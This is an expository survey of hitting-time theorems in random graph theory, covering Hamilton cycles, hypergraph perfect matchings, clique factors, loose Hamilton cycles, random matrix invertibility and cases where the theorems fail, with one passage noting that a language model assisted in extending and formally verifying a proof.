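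The minimum degree is therefore at least 2 with probability tending to $e^{-e^{-c}}$, and Komlós and Szemerédi proved that the probability of a Hamilton cycle has the same limit.

At $c=0$ the limiting probability is 37%, but convergence is slow because the error terms are of order $(\ln\ln n)/\ln n$. In a graph with a million vertices, the expected number of vertices with fewer than two edges is still 1.26, which gives a probability of 28%.

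Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi proved the hitting-time version for Hamilton cycles, as did Bollobás independently. No simple condition like Tutte's describes exactly which graphs have a Hamilton cycle, so the proof has to construct a cycle rather than just list the obstacles and show that each is rare.

### Low-degree vertices are few and far apart

Krivelevich gives an accessible version of the proof. Let $G$ be the graph at the step when its minimum degree reaches 2. With high probability, $G$ has between $\tfrac12n\ln n$ and $n\ln n$ edges, so its average degree is at least about $\ln n$, but a few vertices have far fewer edges. We call a vertex low-degree if it has fewer than $d_0=\delta_0\ln n$ edges, where $\delta_0$ is a small constant.

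These vertices could block a Hamilton cycle if they were close together. Suppose three vertices of degree 2 share a neighbour $x$. A Hamilton cycle would have to use both edges at each of the three, and therefore three edges at $x$, which is impossible. When the minimum degree reaches 2, the expected number of such triples is of order $(\ln n)^3/n^2$, or around $10^{-9}$ for a million vertices. This suggests that the theorem for Hamilton cycles fails much less often than the one for perfect matchings, although it is harder to prove. Most of the arrangements that could block a matching disappear before every vertex has gained a second edge.

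Krivelevich shows that, with high probability, $G$ has fewer than $n^{0.3}$ low-degree vertices and no two of them are within four edges of each other. For two given vertices joined by a path of $r\le4$ edges, the probability that both are low-degree after $\tfrac12n\ln n$ edges is at most $n^{-1.8}$. There are about $n^{r+1}$ possible paths, each present with probability about $((\ln n)/n)^r$, so the expected number of bad paths is at most about

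$$n^{r+1}\left(\frac{\ln n}{n}\right)^r n^{-1.8}=\frac{(\ln n)^r}{n^{0.8}}\to0.$$

With high probability, edges that arrive later do not create a short path. No vertex has more than $10\ln n$ edges during this period, again with high probability, so at most $n^{0.3}(10\ln n)^3$ vertices lie close enough to a low-degree vertex to matter. To create a short path, a new edge would need both ends in this set. The chance of that at any one step is smaller than $n^{-1.3}$, and there are only about $\tfrac12n\ln n$ steps.

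The proof also needs the rest of the edges to be well spread out. With high probability, no small set of vertices contains unusually many of these edges, and any two disjoint sets of $n/\sqrt{\ln n}$ vertices each have at least $n/2$ edges between them.

### Expanders and rotations

A graph is a $(k,2)$-expander if every set of at most $k$ vertices has at least twice as many neighbours outside the set as it has members, so every vertex must have at least two neighbours. A long cycle on its own is a poor expander, because a stretch of consecutive vertices, however long, has only two outside neighbours.

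Expansion helps because it gives us many ways to rearrange a path. Suppose a graph contains the path A–B–C–D–E–F and the edge CF. If we add CF to the path and remove CD, we get A–B–C–F–E–D, which has the same six vertices but ends at D instead of F. This step is called a rotation, and Pósa's technique repeats it. If the graph also has the edge BD, we can add it and remove BC to get A–B–D–E–F–C, which ends at C.

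Each new end is another chance to close the path into a cycle. If AF is missing but AD is present, the first rotation gives the cycle A–B–C–F–E–D–A. If a seventh vertex G has an edge to E, we can remove EF from the cycle and attach G to get the longer path G–E–D–A–B–C–F. When a connected graph has vertices outside the cycle, some edge joins the cycle to one of them, so closing a path into a cycle either produces a Hamilton cycle or lets us extend the path.

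By Pósa's lemma, a longest path in an expander has many possible ends. Let $R$ be the set of all ends we can reach by rotating a longest path while keeping its first vertex fixed. No vertex in $R$ has a neighbour outside the path, because otherwise we could extend the path. By the lemma, every neighbour of $R$ outside $R$ is next to some member of $R$ on the original path.

To see why, take a vertex $y$ on the path that is neither in $R$ nor next to a member of $R$. Every rotation leaves both path edges at $y$ in place, because removing one of them would put $y$ or the vertex next to it into $R$. If an end in $R$ had an edge to $y$, we could rotate using that edge, and the new end would be a vertex next to $y$ on the original path. That vertex would be in $R$, contradicting the choice of $y$.

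Each member of $R$ has at most two vertices next to it on the original path, and the original end has only one, so $R$ has at most $2|R|-1$ outside neighbours. In a $(k,2)$-expander, every set of at most $k$ vertices has at least twice as many outside neighbours as members, so $R$ must have more than $k$ members. With $k=n/4$, more than a quarter of all vertices can be the end of a longest path from the same starting vertex.

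### Boosters, and why extra edges are not allowed

A booster is a missing edge that would either give the graph a Hamilton cycle or make its longest path longer. Suppose a connected $(k,2)$-expander has no Hamilton cycle. We can fix the first vertex of a longest path and reach at least $k+1$ ends, then treat each of those ends as the fixed vertex and reach at least $k+1$ ends on the other side. Adding an edge between the two ends of any of these paths would close it into a cycle. None of these edges can already be present, because the graph would then have a longer path or a Hamilton cycle. We have counted each pair at most twice, so the number of boosters is at least

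$$\frac{(k+1)^2}{2},$$

which for $k=n/4$ is more than $n^2/32$. That is about one sixteenth of all pairs of vertices.

This would make the proof easy to finish if we could add more edges. Each new random edge would be a booster with probability at least about 1/16, and we would need at most $n$ boosters, since each one lengthens the longest path until there is a Hamilton cycle. So about $16n$ extra edges would be enough, which is small compared with $\tfrac12n\ln n$ when $n$ is very large. Probabilists call this sprinkling, and it works well for locating thresholds approximately.

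But this argument can't prove a hitting-time theorem, because even one edge added after the minimum degree reaches 2 comes too late. It would show only that a Hamilton cycle appears soon after the last local obstacle disappears, not at the same step. The boosters have to be among the edges that $G$ already has.

### Finding the boosters inside the graph

Krivelevich solves this by starting with a small part of $G$ and drawing boosters from the rest. He keeps every edge at each low-degree vertex and $d_0$ randomly chosen edges at every other vertex. The resulting subgraph, $\Gamma_0$, has at most $d_0n$ edges, a small fraction of the total, but with high probability it is still an $(n/4,2)$-expander.

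To check this, take a set $S$ of at most $n/4$ vertices. Each low-degree vertex in $S$ has at least two neighbours, and no two of these vertices share a neighbour because they are too far apart. This step needs the minimum degree to be at least two, because a single vertex with one edge would prevent the graph from being a $(k,2)$-expander. The other vertices in $S$ each have at least $d_0$ edges in $\Gamma_0$. If there are at most $n/\sqrt{\ln n}$ of them, their neighbours outnumber them by a factor of at least $(\ln n)^{1/4}$ because the edges are evenly spread, and this is more than enough for large $n$. If there are more, $\Gamma_0$ has an edge between them and every disjoint set of $n/\sqrt{\ln n}$ vertices, so they have at least $n/2$ outside neighbours.

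An $(n/4,2)$-expander is also connected. If it weren't, its smallest component would have at most $n/2$ vertices, and some set of at most $n/4$ of them would need more neighbours than the rest of the component contains.

So if $\Gamma_0$ has no Hamilton cycle, it has more than $n^2/32$ boosters. We need at least one of them to be an edge of $G$. For a fixed subgraph this would be almost certain, because $G$ has at least $\tfrac12n\ln n$ edges and about one pair in sixteen is a booster. However, we chose $\Gamma_0$ by looking at $G$, so we can't treat the other edges of $G$ as independent of that choice.

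Krivelevich gets around this by considering all possible sparse expanders at once. Suppose $G$ has $m$ edges. The expected number of expanders with $i$ edges that $G$ contains without containing any of their boosters is at most about

$$\binom Ni\left(\frac mN\right)^ie^{-m/17}\le\left(\frac{em}{i}\right)^ie^{-m/17}.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose the $i$ edges of the expander, the second factor is roughly the probability that all of them are present, and the third bounds the probability that $G$ contains none of the boosters.

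This bound is small only if the expander is sparse. With $\delta_0=0.001$ and $m=\tfrac12n\ln n$, the smallest relevant value, the expander has at most about $0.002m$ edges for very large $n$, so the first part of the bound is about $e^{0.014m}$. The probability of missing every booster is about $e^{-0.059m}$, so the product is exponentially small. If the expander contained half the edges of $G$, the first part would be $e^{0.85m}$ and the bound would be useless.

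With high probability, then, $G$ contains a booster for every $(n/4,2)$-expander inside it that has no Hamilton cycle and has at most $d_0n+n$ edges. We start with $\Gamma_0$ and add one of its boosters from $G$. The new subgraph is still an expander, because adding edges can't reduce the number of neighbours of a set, and still sparse enough for the same statement to apply. We can therefore keep adding boosters from $G$ until the subgraph has a Hamilton cycle, which takes at most $n$ additions. This cycle lies in $G$ because the subgraph contains only edges of $G$.

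This proof gives no useful information about graphs of realistic size. Alon and Krivelevich use the same argument with $d_0=0.001\ln n$, which is less than 1 until $n$ exceeds $e^{1000}$. Below that size, only isolated vertices could count as low-degree. The expected numbers of small obstacles are a better guide, and judging by them, the theorem probably fails very rarely on a million vertices.

### Denser graphs

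The hitting-time theorem is about the period when the last low-degree vertices disappear. Alon and Krivelevich showed that, for every $p$, the probability of having no Hamilton cycle equals the probability of having minimum degree below 2, up to a factor of $1+o(1)$. Their result also covers denser graphs, where both events are very unlikely.

The proof must show that the other obstacles are rare even compared with a vertex of degree 0 or 1. Since such a vertex may itself be extremely rare, it isn't enough to show that the other obstacles have probability tending to 0. An earlier result of McDiarmid and Yolov (2016) covered only part of the range of $p$ and allowed the ratio of the two probabilities to grow with $n$.

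When $p=1/2$, each possible edge is present or absent with equal probability, and the expected number of vertices with fewer than two edges is exactly $n^2/2^{n-1}$. For 100 vertices this is about $10^{-26}$. An obstacle that requires two vertices to be missing nearly all their edges is much rarer, because the second vertex contributes another factor of about $2^{-n}$. So a single vertex with too few edges is by far the most likely reason for a dense random graph to lack a Hamilton cycle.

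For $p$ up to 0.01, the proof follows Krivelevich's, with bounds tight enough for this comparison. A shorter argument works above 0.01 and starts by removing a vertex $v$ of minimum degree. The rest of the graph is then so well connected that any two of its vertices are the ends of a path through all the others, except with probability much smaller than the probability that the minimum degree is below 2. This follows from a theorem of Václav Chvátal and Erdős. If $v$ has at least two neighbours, joining $v$ to both ends of such a path between two of them completes a Hamilton cycle.

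Alon and Krivelevich also sketch a proof of the corresponding result for perfect matchings. When $n$ is even, the probability of having no perfect matching is $1+o(1)$ times the probability of having an isolated vertex. Instead of boosters, they use "staples", missing edges that would complete a perfect matching or enlarge the largest matching. Each small set of vertices now needs only as many outside neighbours as it has members, rather than twice as many, just as the required minimum degree falls from 2 to 1.

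### Several edge-disjoint Hamilton cycles

Two Hamilton cycles are edge-disjoint if they share no edge. Each cycle uses two edges at every vertex, so a graph with $m$ edge-disjoint Hamilton cycles must have minimum degree at least $2m$. Bollobás and Frieze proved that this degree requirement is again the last to be met. For every fixed $k$, with high probability, the graph has $\lfloor k/2\rfloor$ edge-disjoint Hamilton cycles as soon as its minimum degree reaches $k$. If $k$ is odd, it also has a perfect matching that shares no edge with these cycles (or, when $n$ is odd, a matching that misses only one vertex). The case $k=1$ is the perfect-matching theorem and $k=2$ is the Hamilton-cycle theorem.

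A random graph on a million vertices needs about 8.2 million edges to contain one Hamilton cycle and about 10.8 million to contain two edge-disjoint ones, which require minimum degree 4.

Their proof predates Krivelevich's and handles the ban on extra edges differently. They start with the graph shortly before its minimum degree reaches $k$, when with high probability at most $\ln n$ vertices still have only $k-1$ edges. From then on they keep only the edges that arrive at a vertex with fewer than $k$ edges. If the resulting graph has the required cycles, so does the full graph when its minimum degree reaches $k$.

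To find the cycles, the proof sets aside about $\ln n$ randomly chosen edges of the snapshot. With probability above a fixed positive number, the remaining graph still expands and keeps its longest path or largest matching. If that path or matching could not be improved in the snapshot, none of the edges set aside could join a pair that would lengthen the path or enlarge the matching. Those pairs make up at least a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of all pairs, so the chance that every edge misses them is at most about $(1-\varepsilon)^{\ln n}$, which tends to 0. This has much the same effect as sprinkling, but it uses edges that were already in the graph.

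Briggs, Frieze, Krivelevich, Loh and Sudakov later found an algorithm that gives each edge one of $k$ colours as soon as it arrives, without knowing which edges will come next. With high probability, every colour contains a Hamilton cycle when the minimum degree reaches $2k$. Frieze and Krivelevich conjectured that, for every $p$, the random graph with high probability has $\lfloor \delta/2 \rfloor$ edge-disjoint Hamilton cycles, where $\delta$ is its minimum degree. Several papers together proved this. In *Hitting time of edge disjoint Hamilton cycles in random subgraph processes*, Alon and Krivelevich (2021) extended the hitting-time theorem for a fixed number of cycles to some other host graphs.

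*A hitting-time version of Kotzig's conjecture in random graphs* (Glock, Lichev and Sgueglia, 2026) proves the strongest version. Anton Kotzig conjectured in 1963 that, for every even $n\ge4$, we can divide the edges of the complete graph on $n$ vertices into $n-1$ perfect matchings, any two of which together form a Hamilton cycle. For four vertices, the three matchings are AB and CD, AC and BD, and AD and BC. Glock and colleagues proved that, for every fixed $k$ and even $n$, with high probability the random graph contains $k$ edge-disjoint perfect matchings, any two of which form a Hamilton cycle, at the step when its minimum degree reaches $k$. Pairing up the matchings gives the edge-disjoint Hamilton cycles of Bollobás and Frieze.

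Rotations are harder to use here because each matching belongs to $k-1$ pairs. Two matchings that share no edge form a collection of cycles, and the aim is to merge these into one. A change to one matching might merge two cycles in its union with a second matching but split a cycle in its union with a third. The proof therefore allows only rotations that don't increase the number of cycles in any pair. By a heuristic count, about $2^{2-k}$ of the edges in a matching are suitable, or half of them when $k=3$. Low-degree vertices are also a problem because they have barely enough edges for $k$ matchings. The proof chooses the matching edges at those vertices first and keeps later rotations away from them.

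## Proofs for larger building blocks: hypergraph matchings, clique factors and loose Hamilton cycles

A perfect matching divides the vertices of a graph into pairs. The corresponding problem for groups of three or more stayed open decades longer, because the proof for pairs relies on Tutte's condition and nobody knows a counterpart for larger groups.

In an $r$-uniform hypergraph, every edge is a set of $r$ vertices, so an ordinary graph is the case $r=2$. When $r=3$, we call the edges triples. A perfect matching is defined as before and can exist only when $r$ divides $n$. For example, on six vertices A to F, the triples ABC and DEF form a perfect matching.

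A loose Hamilton cycle is a ring of edges that together cover every vertex. Neighbouring edges share exactly one vertex, and other edges share none. For example, the triples ABC, CDE and EFA form a loose Hamilton cycle on six vertices. A, C and E each lie in two triples, while B, D and F each lie in one.

In an ordinary graph, an $r$-clique is a set of $r$ vertices with an edge between every two of them. An $r$-clique factor is a set of $r$-cliques that covers every vertex exactly once. For example, two separate triangles form a triangle factor on six vertices.

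### Shamir's problem

In 1979, Eli Shamir asked Erdős how many random edges an $r$-uniform hypergraph needs before it is likely to have a perfect matching. Kahn (2019), in *Asymptotics for Shamir's Problem*, recalls Erdős's comment that one can usually guess the answer to such problems almost immediately, but "here we have no idea".

With hindsight, the natural guess is that isolated vertices are the last obstacle. Each edge covers $r$ vertices, so by the coupon collector argument it takes about $(n/r)\ln n$ edges to cover all $n$ vertices. For triples on 999,999 vertices, that is 4.6 million edges out of about $1.7\times10^{17}$ possible triples.

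Proving this is much harder than for graphs. There may be no simple counterpart of Tutte's condition, since deciding whether a 3-uniform hypergraph has a perfect matching is NP-complete, whereas fast algorithms exist for graphs. Jeanette Schmidt and Shamir showed that an average degree growing faster than $\sqrt n$ is enough, and later work lowered this to smaller powers of $n$, still far above the conjectured $\ln n$.

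Johansson, Kahn and Vu (2008), in *Factors in random graphs*, proved that $C_rn\ln n$ edges are enough for a perfect matching, for some constant $C_r$. Kahn (2019) showed that any constant above $1/r$ is enough. Kahn (2020), in *Hitting times for Shamir's Problem*, then proved the hitting-time theorem: for every fixed $r\ge3$, with high probability, the edge that covers the last isolated vertex also completes a perfect matching. Kahn had thought proving this was "probably hopeless", but in retrospect considered finding the right constant the bigger step.

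### Counting the matchings that survive

All three papers prove that a perfect matching exists by showing that there are a great many. Showing that the average number is large would not be enough. Suppose we include each triple on 999,999 vertices independently with the same probability, chosen so that each vertex is in 10 triples on average. The average number of perfect matchings is then about $10^{43,800}$, but about 45 vertices typically have no triple at all, so there is almost never a perfect matching. The average is high only because extremely rare hypergraphs have an enormous number of them.

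The proofs instead start with the complete hypergraph, which has every possible edge, and delete random edges one at a time. On six vertices there are 20 triples and 10 perfect matchings, each made of two triples that share no vertex. Deleting ABC destroys the matching it forms with DEF and leaves nine. DEF is now in none of them, and each of the other 18 triples is still in one.

In general, suppose $j$ edges remain. Every perfect matching uses $n/r$ of them, so deleting a random edge destroys, on average, a fraction $(n/r)/j$ of the surviving matchings. If the fraction is $q$, the logarithm of their number changes by $\ln(1-q)\approx-q$. Adding up the average losses until $M$ edges remain gives a prediction for $\Phi$, the number of perfect matchings left:

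$$\ln\Phi\approx\frac nr\left(\ln\frac{rM}{n}-(r-1)\right).$$

Here $rM/n$ is the average degree. When it is close to $\ln n$, the prediction is about $\left(e^{-(r-1)}\ln n\right)^{n/r}$ perfect matchings. Kahn proves that the true number at the hitting time is at least this, up to a factor of $e^{o(n)}$.

The prediction could fail if some edges were in far more of the matchings than average, because deleting one of them might destroy most of the remaining matchings. By the end, the average edge is in a fraction of about $1/\ln n$ of the surviving matchings. The proof has to show that no edge's share is more than a constant multiple of the average.

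It does this with two claims that support each other. While the count is close to the prediction, no edge is likely to have an outsized share. When no edge does, the random differences between actual and average losses mostly cancel, which keeps the count close to the prediction. For the argument to fail, one claim would have to fail while the other still held, and Kahn shows that this is very unlikely.

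The claim about shares is the harder one. Kahn's main tool is entropy, which measures how spread out a random choice is. For a uniform choice among $\Phi$ matchings, it equals $\ln\Phi$. Kahn found an upper bound on this entropy in terms of the edges' shares. If the number of matchings is close to the prediction, the entropy is so near this bound that most edges must have nearly equal shares. Johansson and colleagues had tracked $\ln\Phi$ only to within a constant multiple of $n$, which is too coarse for this argument. For the remaining edges, Kahn compares how many matchings are left after removing different sets of $r$ vertices. If one edge had far too large a share, many other sets of $r$ vertices would also have counts that were too large.

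### Vertices with very few edges

At the hitting time, the shares cannot all be small, because the last isolated vertex to gain an edge typically has only that edge, and every perfect matching must contain it.

Kahn therefore deals first with the low-degree vertices, as Krivelevich does for Hamilton cycles. Here these are the vertices with fewer than $\varepsilon\ln n$ edges, for a small constant $\varepsilon$. With high probability there are few of them, and we can choose disjoint edges, one at each. We set these edges aside, remove their vertices and look for a perfect matching of the rest. Adding the chosen edges to that matching gives a perfect matching of the whole hypergraph.

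However, the rest is no longer an ordinary random hypergraph. We know that each of its vertices has at least about $\varepsilon\ln n$ edges, which is rarely true of a random hypergraph of this density. The deletions are therefore not quite uniform, and even routine steps become difficult. This is why Kahn first proved the result about the constant separately.

### When a triangle factor appears

Heckel and colleagues proved a version of Kahn's theorem for graphs. For every fixed $r\ge3$ and $n$ divisible by $r$, the random graph process with high probability produces an $r$-clique factor at the step when the last vertex joins an $r$-clique. The local obstacle here is a vertex that lies in no $r$-clique. For triangles, the question goes back to Erdős and Joel Spencer.

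We can estimate when this happens for triangles. Each vertex belongs to $\binom{n-1}2$ possible triangles, and each is present with probability $p^3$. The last uncovered vertices disappear when a vertex is in about $\ln n$ triangles on average, which gives

$$p_0=\left(\frac{\ln n}{\binom{n-1}2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

For $n=999{,}999$ this edge probability is 0.000302, which gives about 151 million edges, compared with 6.9 million for connectivity. The average vertex has 302 edges and lies in 13.8 triangles. The graph has 4.6 million triangles, and a triangle factor uses 333,333 of them.

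The formula gives the right limit but is slightly too low at this size. A vertex with fewer edges than average also has fewer pairs of neighbours that could complete a triangle, so it is more likely to be uncovered. With this correction, the expected number of uncovered vertices is about three at 151 million edges and falls to one at about 156 million.

### Why overlapping cliques are a problem

There are 4.6 million triangles, and a hypergraph on the same vertices needs 4.6 million random triples to have a perfect matching. If the triangles behaved like independent random triples, Kahn's theorem would immediately give the triangle factor.

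But triangles can share edges. At 151 million edges, the graph has about 630,000 pairs of triangles that share an edge. In a random hypergraph with 4.6 million triples, only about $(\ln n)^2$, or 190, pairs of triples share two vertices. The graph has more because two triangles that share an edge need five edges rather than six, which makes such a pair more likely by a factor of $1/p$.

Oliver Riordan and Heckel had already found a partial way around this, using a coupling. A coupling generates two random objects together so that each has the correct distribution but the two are closely related. Theirs generates a random graph and a random hypergraph so that, with high probability, every hypergraph edge is a clique in the graph. Riordan's version covers $r\ge4$ and Heckel's covers triangles.

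For triangles, the algorithm goes through all triples of vertices in turn. For each triple, it calculates the probability $q$ that they form a triangle, given what it has revealed about the graph so far. The hypergraph should contain each triple with probability $\pi$, which is slightly less than $p^3$. If $q\ge\pi$, the algorithm tosses a coin that lands heads with probability $\pi/q$. If the coin lands heads, the algorithm checks whether the triangle is in the graph and, if so, adds the triple to the hypergraph; otherwise it checks nothing. The triple therefore enters with probability $(\pi/q)\cdot q=\pi$, and only if it is a triangle.

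This fails if earlier answers push $q$ below $\pi$. For example, suppose the algorithm has found that ABD and BCE are triangles but ABC is not. The edges AB and BC are then present, so AC must be absent and ACF cannot be a triangle. Heckel avoids this by first matching up rings of three triples, such as ABD, BCE and ACF, in the graph and the hypergraph, then running the algorithm on everything else.

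The coupling works in only one direction, because the graph also has triangles that correspond to no triple. These extra triangles account for most of the difference between the 630,000 overlapping pairs in the graph and the 190 in the hypergraph. Together with Kahn's 2019 theorem, the coupling gives the sharp threshold for clique factors, but Kahn saw "little chance of anything analogous" for the hitting time. An extra triangle might cover the last uncovered vertex too early. Also, two triangles with a common edge can appear at the same step if that edge arrives last, whereas triples always arrive one at a time.

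### Why the overlaps do no harm near the last uncovered vertices

Heckel and colleagues start with the coupled graph and hypergraph at a density just high enough to cover every vertex. They give each edge of the graph a random arrival time. A triangle appears when the last of its three edges arrives, and they give the corresponding triple the same time. If two triples share two vertices, one of them uses an extra, independent random time instead of the shared edge's time. All the triples then arrive in uniformly random order, as required.

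Only $n^{o(1)}$ vertices could be the last to be covered, and each is in very few triples even at the end. The expected number of extra triangles at any one of them is at most $n^{-c}$ for some constant $c>0$, so with high probability none of them has an extra triangle. Overlapping triples are also too rare to matter. On 999,999 vertices, the 190 overlapping pairs involve at most 760 vertices, which are unlikely to include any of the few not yet in a triangle. Triangles and triples therefore correspond exactly around these vertices and arrive at the same times, so the last vertex is covered at the same moment in the graph and the hypergraph.

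Elsewhere, a triple may have arrived by this moment even though its triangle has not. This can happen only to a triple that overlaps with another that arrives shortly afterwards. Heckel and colleagues remove a small random set of triples that, with high probability, includes all of these. They show that the remaining triples still have the distribution of a random hypergraph stopped at its own hitting time. By Kahn's theorem, this hypergraph has a perfect matching with high probability, and every triple in that matching is now a triangle in the graph.

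### Building blocks other than cliques

We can replace cliques with copies of any fixed graph $F$. An $F$-factor is a set of copies of $F$ that covers every vertex exactly once. The local obstacle to an $F$-factor is a vertex that lies in no copy of $F$.

What we can prove depends on how evenly the edges of $F$ are spread. To measure this, we use the number of edges divided by one less than the number of vertices. $F$ is strictly 1-balanced if this ratio is higher for $F$ than for every smaller subgraph with at least two vertices. A cycle on four vertices qualifies, since its ratio is 4/3 and no smaller subgraph exceeds 1. A triangle with one extra edge attached does not, because its ratio is 4/3 but the triangle inside it has 3/2. For such graphs, the hitting times can fail to coincide.

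In *The hitting time of nice factors*, Burghart, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) proved a hitting-time theorem for the graphs that Riordan had called "nice". A nice graph is strictly 1-balanced and 3-connected, and moving one of its edges never produces another copy of the same graph. The class includes cliques on four or more vertices and complete bipartite graphs (every vertex on one side has an edge to every vertex on the other) with at least three vertices on each side. The four-vertex cycle isn't nice, because removing two opposite vertices disconnects it.

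*Sharp Thresholds for Factors in Random Graphs* (Burghart, Heckel and colleagues, 2025) applies to every strictly 1-balanced graph $F$ but proves less than a hitting-time theorem. It shows that an $F$-factor has the same sharp threshold as covering every vertex with a copy of $F$. For four-vertex cycles on a million vertices, that threshold is about 36 million edges. This result still allows a lag between covering the last vertex and completing the factor, and the hitting-time version is still only a conjecture for general strictly 1-balanced graphs.

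### Loose Hamilton cycles

An ordinary Hamilton cycle needs two edges at every vertex, but a loose Hamilton cycle of triples needs only one triple at some vertices, because half of its vertices, which we call private vertices, lie in only one triple of the cycle. The local obstacle is therefore an isolated vertex, as for a perfect matching.

In *Hitting time for loose Hamilton cycles in the random hypergraph process*, León and Liu (2026) proved that when $n$ is even, a loose Hamilton cycle of triples appears with high probability at the step when the last isolated vertex disappears. Daniela Kühn and Deryk Osthus had posed this as a problem. When $n$ is divisible by 6, Kahn's theorem applies at the same step, so a single triple usually completes both a perfect matching and a loose Hamilton cycle. Cycles whose neighbouring triples share two vertices behave differently.

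Alan Frieze and Xavier Pérez-Giménez had already located the threshold to within a factor of $1+o(1)$ by combining several perfect matchings into a cycle. Their method can't work at the hitting time, because the vertex that has just gained its only triple would need a different triple in each matching.

León and Liu make such a vertex private. Suppose B's only triple is ABC. They delete B and require the cycle to contain the pair AC as a link. If they find the cycle AC, CDE, EFA on the remaining vertices, they replace AC with ABC to get a loose Hamilton cycle that includes B. They do the same for every vertex with at most $(\ln n)/100$ triples, choosing disjoint triples so that the required links do not interfere.

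To show that a cycle with these links exists, they adapt Kahn's deletion method to count cycles instead of matchings. Kahn's entropy bound applies only to matchings, so they turn each cycle into a matching. They choose a direction around the cycle and split each vertex shared by two triples into an incoming and an outgoing copy. A triple that leads from $u$ to $v$ and has private vertex $w$ becomes $\{u^{\text{out}},v^{\text{in}},w\}$. The new triples share no vertices, so they form a perfect matching on the enlarged vertex set.

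The method extends to every fixed $r\ge2$ with $n$ divisible by $r-1$. For $r=2$ it gives a new proof of the theorem for ordinary Hamilton cycles, without Pósa's rotations. It also shows that the number of loose Hamilton cycles at the hitting time is

$$e^{o(n)}\left(\frac{(r-1)\ln n}{e^{r-1}}\right)^{n/(r-1)}.$$

A large language model did much of the work of extending the hitting-time theorem beyond triples. León and Liu describe the extension's development as semi-automatic. The model then automatically translated the proof into Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the checked theorem covers all $r\ge3$. Wanfang Chen had explored an extension with the help of GPT, OpenAI's language model, and the attempt to formalise it in Lean exposed gaps that GPT then helped to repair. León and Liu also used GPT 6 Pro to discuss proof strategies and check proofs.

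### A random matrix becomes invertible

Hitting-time theorems also exist outside graph theory. In one example, an $n\times n$ matrix starts with all zeros, and randomly chosen zeros are changed to ones, one at a time. The matrix cannot be invertible while it has a row or column of zeros. Addario-Berry and Eslava (2013), in *Hitting time theorems for random matrices*, proved that, with high probability, it becomes invertible at the step that removes the last zero row or column. For a $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ matrix, this typically takes about 7,600 ones among a million entries. *Sharp transition of the invertibility of the adjacency matrices of sparse random graphs* (2018) also identifies zero rows and columns as the main reason sparse random matrices are not invertible.

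Addario-Berry and Eslava proved the same result for the adjacency matrix of a random graph. This matrix has a row and a column for each vertex and a 1 wherever two vertices share an edge, so a row of zeros corresponds to an isolated vertex. The edge that connects the graph therefore usually also makes the matrix invertible.

Unlike connectivity, invertibility can be lost as we add ones. The matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ is invertible, but changing its zero to a one makes the rows equal and the matrix singular. Earlier proofs of hitting-time theorems relied on properties that adding edges could not destroy.

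A union bound over time also fails to rule out other obstacles when the last zero row or column disappears. This could happen at any of about $n$ steps, and at each step the probability that two rows have their only 1 in the same column is at least of order $(\ln n)^2/n$. Over $n$ steps these probabilities add up to at least order $(\ln n)^2$, so the bound is useless.

Addario-Berry and Eslava avoid this problem by separating the last rows and columns to fill from the rest of the matrix. The time when these rows and columns fill depends only on their own entries, so it is independent of the rest. With the positions of the ones in these rows and columns fixed, they show that the whole matrix is very likely to be invertible at any single density in the relevant range. Averaging over the possible times and positions gives the theorem.

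They believe that two identical rows, each containing a single 1, are the most likely obstacle after zero rows. In an adjacency matrix, these rows belong to the two outer vertices of a cherry. If they are right, the theorem for adjacency matrices should fail about as often as the one for perfect matchings.

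## Cases where the last local obstacle is not the last obstacle

A hitting-time theorem can fail because of the host graph or because of the property itself. In either case, the graph may gain the global property long after the last local obstacle disappears.

### Two cliques joined by one edge

Gacitúa Fuentes and colleagues give a simple example in which the host graph is two separate cliques joined by a single edge. With 500 vertices in each clique, the host has 249,501 edges, which the process adds in random order.

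The last isolated vertex typically disappears after roughly 3,450 edges, just as in the complete graph on 1,000 vertices, because the host has about half as many edges in total and about half as many at each vertex. The joining edge is equally likely to come anywhere in the order, so on average it arrives after about 125,000 edges. It is among the first 3,450 in only 1.4% of runs, and the corresponding figure for a million vertices is 0.003%. So with high probability the two hitting times differ.

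During the long wait, the graph typically consists of two connected pieces, and no vertex has any visible defect. The edge that joins the pieces then doubles the size of the largest one. In the complete graph, the last step usually adds just one vertex to the largest piece.

Whether the joining edge matters depends on the property. Each clique has an even number of vertices, so a perfect matching doesn't need the joining edge and usually appears when the last isolated vertex gains an edge. If the cliques had 499 and 501 vertices, every perfect matching would have to use the joining edge. A Hamilton cycle never appears, because it would need a second edge between the cliques to return to its starting point.

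A few more joining edges don't restore the theorem. With 100 of them, the two halves are still separate after 3,450 edges in about one run in four. With 500, they are still separate in about one run in a thousand. In general, the number of joining edges has to be much larger than $n/\ln n$.

### A factor that needs more triangles

Even when the host graph is complete, covering every vertex may not be enough for a factor. Burghart and colleagues credit Janson, Łuczak and Ruciński with an example, published in 2000, in which the thresholds for covering and for a factor differ. We can see how with a triangle that has a fourth vertex, the tail, attached to one corner. A factor of these graphs splits the $n$ vertices into $n/4$ triangles, each with its own tail.

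A vertex can fairly easily lie in a copy of this graph, because it can be the tail whenever one of its neighbours is in a triangle. In a random graph on a million vertices, the last vertex is covered at around 37 million edges. The average vertex then has about 74 neighbours, and nearly one vertex in five is in a triangle, so a vertex with no neighbour in a triangle is extremely rare.

However, the factor needs 250,000 disjoint triangles, and at that point the graph has only about 68,000 triangles in total. It reaches 250,000 at about 57 million edges, and the factor takes longer because its triangles can't overlap. The gap widens as $n$ grows, since covering every vertex requires an edge probability of order $(\ln n)^{1/4}n^{-3/4}$, while the factor requires one of order $n^{-2/3}$.

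Alon and Yuster proved in *Threshold functions for H-factors* that $n^{-2/3}$ is the right order, which Ruciński had found earlier and independently. Their proof first finds $n/4$ disjoint triangles, then adds a second batch of random edges to attach the tails. This batch gives each leftover vertex about $\tfrac34n^{1/3}$ edges to the triangles on average, or 75 when $n$ is a million. Matching tails to triangles requires only about $\ln n$, so attaching the tails is easy once there are enough triangles. The same method answered a question of Erdős about triangles with a tail at every corner.

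Johansson and colleagues describe the problem in terms of roles. In a factor, each position in the small graph must be filled by $n/v$ different vertices, where $v$ is the number of vertices in the small graph. In the example, each corner of the triangle needs 250,000 vertices, but only about 185,000 vertices are in any triangle when the last uncovered vertex becomes covered. Checking whether each vertex is covered does not reveal this shortage.

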